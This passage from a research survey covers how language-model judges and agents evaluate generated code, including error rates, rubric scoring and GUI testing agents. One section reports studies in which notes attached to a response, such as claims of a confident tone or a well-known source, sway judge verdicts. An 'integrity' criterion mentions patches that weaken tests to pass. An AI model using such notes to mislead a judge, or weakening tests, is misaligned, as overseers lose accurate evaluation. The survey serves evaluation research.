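| A supposed error of logic, often with no input that would expose it | 48.2% |
| A requirement that the specification doesn't contain | 14.1% |
| A supposed boundary error, such as < where ≤ belongs | 13.2% |
| A misreading of the specification | 11.7% |
| Anything else, including style and speed | 12.8% |

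A judge's explanation can be misleading even when its verdict is right. One buggy program counts a number's digits by removing them one at a time, but stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The judge correctly predicted that the output would be wrong, but described the fault as missing logic when the program only needed a different value. When GPT-4o, given the full prompt, correctly rejected a HumanEval program, its explanation identified the symptom 98% of the time but the type of bug only 59% of the time.

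Jin and Chen treat the benchmarks' reference solutions as correct, so some of the programs they count as correct may be defective. Liu and colleagues found 18 defective reference solutions in HumanEval, but these could explain at most 18 of GPT-4o's 120 rejections.

### Running the judge's own fix

Under the full prompt, a judge that rejects a program also supplies a corrected version. Jin and Chen use this fix to check the verdict. Their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the specification. There are four main outcomes:

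- Both versions pass and behave alike. The fix was unnecessary, so the filter accepts the original.
- The original passes and the fix fails. The fix introduced a fault, so the filter accepts the original.
- The original fails and the fix passes. The rejection stands.
- Both versions fail. The filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and has the judge reconsider up to twice, with the failed tests in its prompt. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

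The false-fail rate, averaged over the five models, fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. False passes rose slightly in most cases. For example, GPT-4o's false-pass rate on HumanEval went from zero to 1.8%.

However, the filter relies on the benchmark's own tests, which the reference solutions already pass. Running those tests without a judge would have accepted nearly all of the correct programs. The remaining false fails probably come from faulty generated tests or from replies without a usable fix. A developer with new code and no tests would have only generated tests, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* found that model-written suites often reject correct programs. The experiment shows that execution can correct a judge's errors, but not how well this would work for code that has no tests yet, where a judge is most needed.

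### Newer judges and the faults they miss

Four of Jin and Chen's five models came out between May 2024 and March 2025. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. Under the direct prompt, it rejected as much correct code as GPT-4o on HumanEval and more on MBPP. *DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer judges on a different task, noticing things that a model has made up, such as a function that a library doesn't contain.

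The researchers took real code from GitHub, removed a piece and prepared two versions of the missing piece. One was the original, and the other changed a single element to an invented method, parameter or import, or to a variable that didn't exist at that point. They ran both versions of all 1,951 samples to confirm that the original worked and the altered one produced the expected error. They then showed each judge the two versions separately and counted a sample as correct only if the judge accepted the original and rejected the altered version.

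| Judge | Accepts original | Rejects alteration | Both right | Both right, imports | Both right, undefined variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.2% | 93.8% | 92.1% | 83.4% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 96.9% | 91.2% | 88.2% | 75.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.8% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 80.3% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 86.5% | 82.8% | 67.9% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.1% | 71.6% | 52.3% | 48.7% | 58.0% |

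Invented imports were the hardest type of error to detect for five of the eight judges tested, including the best one. The line `from sklearn.neural import DeepClassifier` looks plausible because sklearn is a real library. A reader has to know that sklearn has no such module to reject the line, whereas running the program produces an error at once. An undefined variable is much easier to spot because the file itself shows that the variable was never defined.

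The stronger judges here rarely rejected correct code, unlike the models in Jin and Chen's study. The task may explain part of the difference, because these judges checked small pieces of working code, while Jin and Chen's models checked whole functions against descriptions. The prompt here also asked for reasoning before the score. Erfanian and colleagues selected samples that had misled judges in an earlier round, so judges would probably miss fewer inventions in ordinary code. GPT-5.2-Codex was one of the judges in that round, which may have put it at a disadvantage against the Claude models.

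In the first round, before the researchers had run the code, GPT-5.2-Codex was the best of the four judges but got both versions right for only 56% of imports and 90% of undefined variables. Erfanian and colleagues warn that the first-round labels are noisy, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the alterations and some may have been valid code by accident. A judge that correctly accepted one would have been marked wrong, so these figures are a lower bound on the judges' accuracy. The table uses only samples that the researchers had run, so the warning doesn't apply to it.

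*DELULU* leaves out logic errors, which don't always cause a crash. *DevBench*, by Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026), gives some evidence on these. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score short pieces of generated code for relevance and helpfulness, up to 10 points in total, and compared its scores with three human annotators' scores on 450 samples. The scores agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but differed by more than two points in 50 cases.

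| How the judge differed from the annotators | Cases |
|---|---|
| Too high: plausible code with a subtle logical error | 19 |
| Too high: extra code that the task didn't call for | 12 |
| Too low: brief but accurate documentation | 13 |
| Too low: unusual code that works | 6 |

The judge's score was too high in 31 of the 50 cases. The 19 logical errors include off-by-one boundaries, references to the wrong variable, and operators that the programming language applies in an unexpected order. The faulty date function in HumanEval has the last kind of bug. Kumarappan and colleagues examined only large disagreements, so these counts don't show how often the judge misses a logical error. That would require knowing how many of the 450 samples contained one.

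Across the whole benchmark, the judge often gave high scores to code that failed its tests. Mistral Medium 3.5 received the highest average score, 9.22, but its code passed the tests only 32.1% of the time. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, 43.5%, and an average score of 6.11. Some divergence is natural because the judge was scoring helpfulness, not correctness. But Mistral's C# code averaged 9.26 although none of it passed and its measured similarity to the reference code was zero. That result is too extreme for this explanation and suggests that something went wrong in the evaluation itself.

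### Order, comments and other irrelevant features

A judge should give the same verdict on two programs that behave identically, whatever their variable names, comments or formatting. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether judges do this and, according to Zhao and colleagues, found that redundant code, which doesn't change how a program works, can mislead them.

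Zhao and colleagues tested twelve possible influences on a judge's choice between two responses, using pairs from CodeJudgeBench and leaving the code unchanged. One was the order of the responses. The other eleven were short notes comparing them, such as claims that 90% of developers preferred the first response's style, that it was a refined revision of the second, or that it came from a well-known model. The note was always attached to the first response.

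For two small open models, the researchers placed the correct response first in one run and second in another. A note that favours the first response therefore helps in one run and hurts in the other. The table shows the results for choosing between two programs.

| Judge | Note about the first program | Accuracy, correct program first | Accuracy, correct program second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
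| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Long and detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Confident tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Long and detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% |

On average, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was barely better than guessing even without a note. When the note said that the first response had a confident tone, the model chose that response about 92% of the time, whether or not it was correct. Qwen3-4B could tell good programs from bad ones to some extent, and the same note shifted its accuracy by about nine points in each direction. But Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only 44% of the pairs across all tasks, and the accuracy figures exclude the rest.

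Both models were less likely to choose a program when a note described it as long and detailed. The program's length never changed, so this doesn't show that judges dislike long code.

To save money, Zhao and colleagues tested the GPT model with notes only when the correct response came first. Calling that response a refined revision raised accuracy on programs from 80.0% to 89.2%, but a judge that just believed the note would also have scored higher, so the gain is not evidence of better judgement. The clearest damage was on pairs of test cases, where accuracy fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when the note said that the first response came from a well-known model, and to 61.0% when it mentioned rich formatting and trivia.

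Repeating a judgement doesn't reveal this kind of error. Without a note, the GPT model made the same choice between test cases in two runs 70% of the time. With the note about formatting and trivia, agreement rose to 82% even though accuracy fell, because the note pushed the model towards the same wrong answers each time.

Swapping the order of the two programs is a more useful check. If a judge picks whichever program comes first both times, its choice is no evidence of which one is better. Jiang and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which stops a preference for one position from inflating a judge's score. Kumarappan and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring one piece of code at a time, and they also hid which model had written it.

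Jiang and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when they saw the full response, including comments and the writer's reasoning. Stripping out comments would keep a confident but false one from influencing the judge, but it would also remove text that helps the judge understand the code.

### What a judge can do that tests cannot

A developer can use a judge before anyone has written a test. A judge can also accept solutions that test writers did not anticipate. In pylint-4551, for example, a judge that reads only the issue and the patch has no reason to require a function called `get_annotation`. Datacurve relied on this flexibility when it used an LLM judge to look for mistakes in SWE-bench Pro's tests.

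*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) examines whether language models acting as judges can recover good solutions that strict tests reject. The researchers had the judges select correct solutions from a set of attempts at each problem, then trained a code-writing model on those selections. The trained model did about as well as one trained on solutions that passed a structured test suite, and better than one trained on solutions that passed only minimal tests. This makes judges a practical option for choosing training data. It doesn't show that their individual verdicts are as reliable as the structured tests, because a model may still learn well from data that includes some wrong solutions.

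Judges can also comment on design problems that tests can't detect, such as a patch that duplicates an existing function or will be hard to maintain. METR's maintainers rejected some working patches for code quality alone. Written comments help a developer revise one program but are hard to compare across hundreds of programs, so researchers began giving judges lists of weighted criteria.

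## Scoring code against a rubric, from 2024 on

A single pass-or-fail verdict suits a short function but gives much less information about a whole application. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had three agent systems attempt 55 small AI development projects. MetaGPT finished none of them and GPT-Pilot and OpenHands finished one each, so pass-or-fail results barely separate the three. But MetaGPT met only 22% of the projects' 365 requirements, compared with 45% for GPT-Pilot and 43% for OpenHands.

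A rubric fixes in advance what a judge looks at and how much each part matters. A judge asked only for a score out of ten would have to decide both itself, and might decide differently for the next program. A rubric also divides the assessment into questions small enough to answer from a few files.

### From criteria to a score

Someone first writes the criteria and gives each one a weight according to its importance. A judge then marks every criterion as met or unmet. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria:

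score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the program meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose that an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and two agents submit patches.

| Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each order leads to exactly one charge | 4 | unmet | met |
| The patch changes only the payment code | 3 | met | unmet |
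| A new test covers repeated clicks on "Pay" | 2 | met | unmet |
| New names follow the project's style | 1 | met | met |
| Score | 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Patch A gets the higher score, although the shop still charges people twice. The usual solution is to make the core criterion mandatory, so that any patch that fails it scores 0. Patch A then drops to 0 and patch B stays at 0.5. Raising the core weight from 4 to 7, more than the other three weights combined, would also put patch B ahead, at 0.62 to patch A's 0.46, but patch A would still get nearly half the marks without fixing the bug.

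A judge's mistake changes the score more when the criterion is mandatory. If the judge wrongly marks the core criterion as unmet, a perfect patch scores 0, instead of the 0.6 it would get if that criterion were not mandatory. The risk of such an error grows with each mandatory criterion, as it does with each expected answer in a model-written test suite.

### DevBench and DevAI

*Prompting Large Language Models to Tackle the Full Software Development Lifecycle* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DevBench, one of the first benchmarks to cover a whole project. It has 22 code repositories in Python, C/C++, Java and JavaScript. Starting from a requirements document, a model has to design the software, set up its environment, and write the code and tests. A 2026 benchmark by Kumarappan and colleagues is also called DevBench but is unrelated.

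Li and colleagues check the code by running human-written tests. A design can't be run, so an LLM judge assesses the diagrams and the planned file layout under two headings. "General principles" includes whether the parts are clear, practical and not too dependent on each other, and "faithfulness" covers whether the design follows the instructions. Li and colleagues report high agreement between the judge and human annotators. But the headings are much the same for every project, so the judge has to work out what they mean for each one.

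Zhuge and colleagues built DevAI, a set of 55 tasks, each with specific requirements. One task is to write a script that hides text in images. Its requirements are, in order, to set up the script according to a blog post, to produce images at 1080p resolution, and to produce images containing the word "FUTURE". The second and third requirements each depend on the one before.

Under the stricter of DevAI's two scores, a requirement counts only if its prerequisites are also met. This rule lowers GPT-Pilot's result from 44.8% of requirements to 29.0%, OpenHands's from 42.9% to 28.7%, and MetaGPT's from 22.1% to 6.6%. More than two-thirds of the requirements MetaGPT appeared to meet had prerequisites that it failed.

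Three experts first judged every requirement separately, and pairs of them disagreed on about 10% to 30% of the verdicts. They then argued each case until they agreed. Zhuge and colleagues used this consensus to test a plain LLM judge and an agent judge. The agent judge maps the project's files, finds the ones relevant to a requirement, reads them, including images and other output, and gives a verdict without running the program. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the consensus when it had only the finished files. The last row shows the score a checker would get by marking every requirement as unmet.

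| Source of the verdicts | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LLM judge | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Agent judge | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| One expert, on average | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| "Unmet" every time | 77.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |

On OpenHands, the plain judge did hardly better than a checker that rejects everything. It judged that only 11% of the requirements were met, when the true figure was 43%. The agent judge did about as well as a single expert, even though the experts had an advantage because their own opinions had gone into the consensus.

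Most of the improvement came from finding the right evidence. On OpenHands, an agent that could only prompt the model for a verdict agreed with the consensus 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 76% with a map of the project, 82% once the agent could read files, and 90% once it could locate the relevant ones. Giving the agent a memory of its earlier verdicts made it less accurate, because one mistake led to others.

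In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues later wrote reference solutions for DevAI and checked them with the same agent-judge method. The judge sometimes marked requirements as unmet when the output was correct, and more capable judge models made the same kind of mistake.

### PaperBench's tree of criteria

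*PaperBench*, created at OpenAI by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), has agents reproduce the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers, writing all the code themselves. Its rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria. The researchers wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors and kept splitting requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. This took several weeks per paper. The agent doesn't see the rubric and has to infer from the paper what to reproduce.

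The criteria form a tree, with the reproduction of the whole paper at the top, the main contributions below it, and the individual criteria at the ends of the branches. The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. A criterion with half the weight in a branch worth a quarter of the total counts for one-eighth of the final score.

Arranging criteria in a weighted tree stops a long list of similar ones from dominating the score. One paper's rubric has 1,963 criteria, and 1,815 of them concern whether particular steps of the experiments ran. In a flat list with equal weights, these would make up 92% of the score. In a tree, their influence depends on the weights people gave to the branches.

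Starace and colleagues tested LLM judges by grading attempts at five papers by hand and comparing the judges' verdicts with their own on each criterion. OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect judge would score 1. They call this judge a reasonable stand-in for a person, though less accurate than an expert, and warn that nobody had yet tested it on submissions designed to fool it.

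### Rubrics written by an agent

Starace and colleagues found in early 2025 that leading models couldn't write a reliable rubric from start to finish. Less than a year later, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, handed that work to an agent. The team, at Scale AI, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore a repository, read the code related to an issue, and then write criteria on four axes:

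- *File change*: the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient.
- *Spec alignment*: the patch does what the issue asks.
- *Integrity*: the patch doesn't cheat, for example by weakening tests.
- *Runtime*: the code should behave as intended when it runs.

Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). GPT-5 then marks each patch against the list without running any code. When it graded 100 of these criteria five times each, its verdict varied on only two.

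Raghavendra and colleagues tested the method as a way to choose among attempts. Two open models each wrote 16 patches for every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and each method picked one patch per problem. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
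| LLM judge's overall score | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Agentic rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

With the two models tested, the rubrics beat the next-best method by 3.5 and 4.0 points, or about 18 and 20 problems. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so neither lead is conclusive alone, but the rubrics came first both times. Combining the rubrics with agent-written tests did better than using either alone.

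The quality of the rubric mattered more than the quality of the judge. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, rubrics written by the best models gave a success rate of about 54%, while those written by Qwen3-32B gave about 43%, not far above random choice. Replacing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the judge lowered the success rate by less than two points.

Access to the repository also improved Sonnet 4.5's rubrics. Without it, they lost 4.0 points on one model's patches and 1.4 on the other's. In a summary of the work, Raghavendra and colleagues contrast a vague criterion, that a patch should touch the right code path, with one that names the file to change and the interface to preserve. A judge can apply the more specific criterion more easily.

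A specific criterion can also penalize a correct patch, which is the main fault of strict tests. One of the agent's criteria for a SymPy issue requires a new method called `visit_Compare` in a particular class. A patch that solves the problem elsewhere would lose marks, much as patches for pylint-4551 failed for lacking a function called `get_annotation`. This happens often enough that the developers' own patches averaged only 0.82 on Sonnet 4.5's rubrics, although a rubric that asked only for what a correct fix needs should give them close to 1. They lost marks most consistently on the file-change axis, where the criteria often prescribed the exact location of an edit.

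The rubrics did find some faults that the tests missed. In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure containing an inset, a small plot inside a larger one. A patch by Qwen3-32B avoided the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero, and it passed every test. But Matplotlib ignored the inset when laying out the saved figure. The rubric required insets to keep their correct position and size.

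The researchers examined patches for 100 problems, looking at those that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5, which had also graded the patches, classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It classed the other 46% as of little use because they required one particular fix, repeated another criterion, or rested on false assumptions about the tests, such as that the patch should change them. People might classify the criteria differently.

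Another weakness is that many criteria are very easy to meet. The agent wrote 22 criteria for django-13417, an issue about a property that wrongly reports some query results as sorted. They include leaving certain files alone, not skipping tests and preserving behaviour that already works. A patch that changed nothing would meet about 15 of them. This helps explain why failing patches typically scored 0.4 to 0.5, and it's a good reason to make the core behaviour mandatory. In a long rubric, missing an essential criterion may also barely lower the score. If 20 criteria have an average weight of 2, a patch that misses only one "must have" still scores 0.925.

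### Engineers with and without a shared rubric

Every comparison with human judgement assumes that people agree on what counts as correct. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption at Google. Three engineers saw the bug reports and human fixes for five bugs. Each then wrote a rubric alone and used it to label 52 patches valid or invalid. All the patches had passed the test that reproduces the bug.

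The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For the three engineers, it was only 0.31. They differed over the cause of a bug, whether to tolerate unnecessary changes, and requirements other than correct behaviour. When two engineers used the same rubric, kappa rose to between 0.53 and 0.84. Three new engineers, using rubrics that the first three had refined together, reached 0.66.

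Each engineer also judged the patches a second time with a colleague's rubric. Their two sets of verdicts agreed with a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49, which is lower than the agreement between two engineers using the same rubric. With only five bugs, the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that much of the apparent difference in expertise is a difference in what people think they should check. Agreement under a shared rubric doesn't show that the verdict is right, because everyone who uses the rubric will repeat its mistakes.

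For the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted rubrics for 50 bugs that Google's sanitizers had found. These tools detect faults such as the use of uninitialised memory. One engineer edited each draft and a second checked the edits. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting things. In 31 drafts they removed needless constraints, such as a requirement that the change be minimal, and in 10 they removed details that only the human fix would match.

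Gemini then judged 115 patches. These rubrics have no weights, unlike Scale's, and a patch is valid only if it meets every requirement. Three engineers labelled the same patches with the refined rubrics. They agreed unanimously on 81 from the start and settled the rest by discussion. Precision is the share of accepted patches that the engineers considered valid, and recall is the share of valid patches that the judge accepted. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

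| What the judge received | Patches | Kappa | Precision | Recall | Valid patches rejected | Invalid patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined rubric | all 115 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 3 of 44 | 22 of 71 |
| Refined rubric | 81 unanimous | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 2 of 35 | 8 of 46 |
| Unedited draft | all 115 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 15 of 44 | 19 of 71 |
| Human fix, no rubric | all 115 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 7 of 44 | 29 of 71 |

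With refined rubrics, 49 of the judge's 52 rejections were correct, so a developer could discard those patches with little risk. Its acceptances were much less reliable, as about a third of the accepted patches were invalid. Many of these 22 invalid patches were hard cases, and the engineers had also disagreed about 14 of them.

Human edits to the rubrics cut the number of wrongly rejected patches from 15 to 3, but the judge accepted slightly more invalid patches than before. Shi and colleagues credit the edits with improving both precision and recall, but precision rose only because the judge accepted many more valid patches. This fits with the edits, which mostly removed requirements. The comparison also favours the refined rubrics, because the engineers used those same rubrics to decide which patches were valid.

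"Valid" here covers more than whether a patch fixes the bug. One sample rubric requires a variable to be initialized inside the definition of a data structure, so a patch that sets the same value elsewhere would fail. On a larger set of 504 patches that passed the reproduction test, the judge rejected 219. About 61% of those rejections were for breaking a guideline in the rubric, often on style or design. Some of the rejected patches may well have fixed the bug. In this respect, the verdicts are closer to METR's question of what maintainers would merge than to a test of behaviour.

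### Weights that developers would choose

A judge that compares programs without a rubric still gives some qualities more weight than others. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) estimated these weights and compared them with developers'. Its system, TRACE, uses developers' real choices between two AI responses, with about 500 choices for each of three activities: completing code in an editor, editing code on request, and asking for programming help in a chat.

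The researchers had 13 judges choose between the same responses. The best judge for each activity matched the developers' choices 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures count only pairs where the judge made the same choice whichever response came first. Developers' tastes vary, so 100% isn't a realistic target. On a sample of 30 pairs per activity, the majority choice of a group of human annotators matched the original developer's choice 67% to 83% of the time.

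To find out why the judges differed from developers, Mittal and colleagues listed criteria based on differences that a language model and human annotators had noticed between responses. A model recorded which response in each pair better met each criterion. The researchers then fitted separate statistical models to the developers' choices and each judge's choices to estimate how much weight each gave to every criterion. The weights differed significantly for eight criteria.

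For code completion, judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the code fits the required function and logic, and less to whether it's explicit and clear. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they gave too much credit for explanations and too little for details specific to the user's problem. In one example, two completions calculate how long a stock's price has stayed at or below its current level. The developer chose the one that sets the first day's value explicitly, while five of the eight judges with a consistent preference chose the shorter one.

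This doesn't make the judges worse at deciding whether code works. Developers have rarely tested a completion when they pick it, and it's reasonable to base a verdict on correctness mainly on function. The results matter when a score is supposed to represent what developers want. Fixed weights prevent the judge from choosing how much each criterion counts, but if a language model also writes the rubric, as in Scale's system, the weights may reflect the same preferences.

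### Missing criteria and code that nobody ran

The formula divides by the weight of the criteria in the rubric, so a program can score 1 while violating a requirement that the rubric omits. The Google engineers added something to only 3 of the 50 drafts. This could mean that the drafts were nearly complete, or that the engineers overlooked omissions, since people notice an unreasonable requirement more easily than a missing one, as the reviews of SWE-bench Pro showed for tests. A rubric written from the human fix is also likely to omit anything the fix overlooked.

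Even with a complete rubric, a judge that has only the source code has to predict how the program will behave. It can't measure whether the program meets an item such as "The page loads within two seconds." The Google judge cited compilation errors when it rejected five patches, all of which had already compiled and passed the reproduction test.

PaperBench provides a comparison between judging code and judging results. Some of its criteria cover whether the source code is correct, others whether a step ran, and others whether the results match those in the original paper. Before grading, the researchers run each submission on a clean machine and save its log and output files for the judge. The o3-mini judge scored an F1 of 0.72 on source code, 0.82 on execution and 0.94 on results. Part of this difference may be because comparing numbers in a file with numbers in a paper is easier than following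 an algorithm.

The agents earned most of their marks on source code, where the judge was weakest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main experiment, scored 35.4% on source code but 1.8% on execution and 0.7% on results. A cheaper version of the benchmark uses only the source-code criteria. For o1, scores on that version correlated at only 0.48 with scores on the full benchmark. Starace and colleagues conclude that it isn't practical to fully verify that code is correct without running it.

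Their solution requires each submission to have a script that runs everything and leaves a record. A game or website may do nothing worth recording until somebody clicks or types, so a judge needs another way to get evidence.

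## Agents that operate the running program, from 2025 on

Some faults in a website or game appear only when somebody uses it. A button may do nothing, or a form may accept an address and lose it when the page reloads. *PlayCoder* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) shows a copy of the game Flappy Bird, written by GPT-4o-mini, that compiles and runs without an error. But the bird flies through the pipes when it should die on hitting one, so the game never ends.

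Faults of this kind are common in generated websites. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 502 small tasks for generated web pages, such as editing a question or opening a tab. People then tried each task on the live page and found that 223 didn't work.

| Why the task failed | Share of the 223 |
|---|---|
| A control is on the page but does nothing | 35.9% |
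| The control is missing | 30.9% |
| An earlier step that the task needs doesn't work | 15.2% |
| Content doesn't load | 9.0% |
| The task itself is unreasonable, ambiguous or too detailed | 8.5% |
| An animation is missing | 0.5% |

A screenshot can show that a tab is missing, but not whether a button works. *I-WebGenBench* (2026), which covers 201 interactive pages for explaining science, finds that models reliably produce pages that compile and look complete but struggle to make them respond coherently. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) reports a similar gap between how pages look and how they behave, which image-only checks can't detect.

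The 8.5% in the table, about 19 tasks, are faults in the test cases, not the web pages. One test case tells the checker to scroll through old chat messages, but the expected result, which a language model supplied, is that the user is logged out. An agent that operates the program still needs an oracle that gives the correct expected result.

### Why a fixed script breaks

Developers have long tested websites with scripts that control a browser. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, a public implementation of an OpenAI benchmark, describes 463 freelance programming jobs on the code of Expensify, an expense-management app. To score a patch, the benchmark rebuilds the app, starts its server and runs tests in Playwright, which lets a script find a button, click it and compare the result with what should appear. The same tests work on every model's patch because the models all change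 the same app, which already has most of the buttons and labels.

A benchmark whose task is to build a new website has no such common ground. Suppose a script looks for a button labelled "Submit order". One model's shop has a button labelled "Place order", and another's requires the customer to open the basket first. The script fails both shops, even if both can take orders. The same kind of false fail occurred in pylint-4551, where the tests needed a function called `get_annotation`. The benchmark's instructions could specify every label, but they would then dictate part of the interface design.

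*You Don't Know Until You Click* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls scripted checks brittle for this reason. Some benchmarks still use them. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) gives the example of FrontendBench, which has 148 website requests with tests written for Puppeteer, another tool for controlling a browser.

Scripts are even harder to use for games. On an ordinary web page, a script finds a button through the *DOM*, the browser's tree of everything on the page. Peng and colleagues point out that many games draw directly as pixels, so there is no tree to search.

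### How an agent checks a feature

A GUI agent looks at the screen and works out where to click, so it can recognise that "Place order" does the job of "Submit order". Bian and colleagues built one called AppEvalPilot. It checks an application in five steps:

1. *Test case.* A language model reads the requirements and writes test cases, with a limit of about 15 to 20 per application. One might be to add a task called "Buy milk" to a to-do list, reload the page and confirm that the task is still there.
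2. *Observation.* The agent takes a screenshot and reads the accessibility tree, a text description of the interface that screen readers also use.
3. *Action.* It writes a line or two of code that moves the mouse, clicks or types. It then observes the result and chooses the next action.
4. *Evidence.* It records what it did and how the application responded.
5. *Verdict.* It compares the response with the expected result and answers pass, fail or uncertain.

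The agent can go wrong at any step, for example by clicking beside a button, overlooking a menu or running out of moves. Li and colleagues allowed their agent 5 moves for a simple interaction and 15 for a complex one. Bian and colleagues count "uncertain" as a fail, so the agent's uncertainty lowers the software's score.

*WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, May 2025) was an early benchmark of this kind. It has 101 requests for websites and 647 test cases, which GPT-4o drafted and people filtered and corrected. The WebVoyager agent carries out the test cases. The best system, the coding tool Bolt.diy with the model DeepSeek-R1, passed only 27.8% of them.

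That score depends on the agent as well as the websites. *WebGen-Agent* (2025), a later system for building websites, used the model Qwen2.5-VL-32B to run the benchmark's functional tests. Bian and colleagues tried WebVoyager with the same model on a different set of generated applications. It marked 35% of the test cases as passed, whereas people marked 65% as passed. If the agent was anywhere near as strict on WebGen-Bench, the 27.8% score is considerably too low.

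One way to reduce this problem is to test the agent before using it. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* keeps only original web pages on which its agent can complete every planned action, leaving 103 pages and 871 actions. If the agent fails on a model's copy of one of these pages, the failure is then more likely to come from a defect in the copy. The agent could still have trouble with a copy that works but has a different layout.

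### How often AppEvalPilot agrees with people

Bian and colleagues tested AppEvalPilot on their own benchmark, RealDevBench, which has 194 requests for complete applications. Half of the applications mainly display information, and the rest are for data, analysis or games. Each request includes a list of features, and some also include images, audio or datasets to use.

For the comparison with people, the researchers had Lovable, a commercial AI system, build 49 of the applications. Three software testers carried out every test case by hand and marked it as pass, fail or uncertain. They also scored each feature separately, and a senior expert checked those scores. AppEvalPilot's verdicts on the test cases were 92% accurate, compared with 76% for Browser-Use, the next-best agent, and 74% for WebVoyager using a Claude model. (The paper's conclusion gives 87% for AppEvalPilot, without explaining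 the difference.)

A later study, *DiagEval* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports much worse results for the same tool. On 429 RealDevBench test cases, AppEvalPilot was 65.0% accurate with Gemini 3 Flash and 69.9% with Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers also worked on the original paper, so they are unlikely to have misused the tool.

The two studies used applications from different AI builders and had different people label the results. In the first study, AppEvalPilot also wrote the test cases, which may have made them easier for it to carry out. It marked 74% of the cases as passed, while people marked 65% as passed, which suggests that most of its errors were false passes. But in the later study, 132 of its 150 errors with Gemini were false fails. The 92% figure is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the tool would be on other software.

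### Agents compared with judges that read the code

Bian and colleagues also compared AppEvalPilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored the same 49 projects without using them. On average, Claude's scores were 2.79 times as far from the human scores as AppEvalPilot's when Claude read the source code, and 3.34 times as far when it looked at screenshots. But Claude was rating code quality and the page's appearance, while the people were rating whether the features worked, so the comparison doesn't show how well a judge would do if asked the same question as the agent.

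Li and colleagues asked the same question. They had an agent, UI-TARS-1.5, try each of the 502 tasks on the live page, and had two language models read the page's code and predict whether the task would work. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Checker | Evidence | Working tasks rejected, of 279 | Broken tasks accepted, of 223 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
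| UI-TARS-1.5 | operating the page | 83 | 42 | 75.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | source code | 28 | 97 | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | source code | 18 | 114 | 73.7% |

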